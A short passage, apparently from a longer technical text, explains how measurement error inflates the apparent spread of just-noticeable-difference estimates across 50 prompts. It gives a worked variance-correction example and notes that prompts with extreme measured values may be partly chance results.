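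A distribution can also exaggerate how much contexts differ, because every measured JND contains error. Suppose an experimenter runs a short staircase on each of 50 prompts, with a standard error of 0.5 units per prompt, and the measured JNDs have a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting the error variance leaves

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.62$$

as the estimated standard deviation of the true JNDs. The prompts with the smallest and largest measured JNDs are also likely to be partly lucky or unlucky, so the experimenter should test them again before concluding that the control works unusually well on one kind of request or badly on another.
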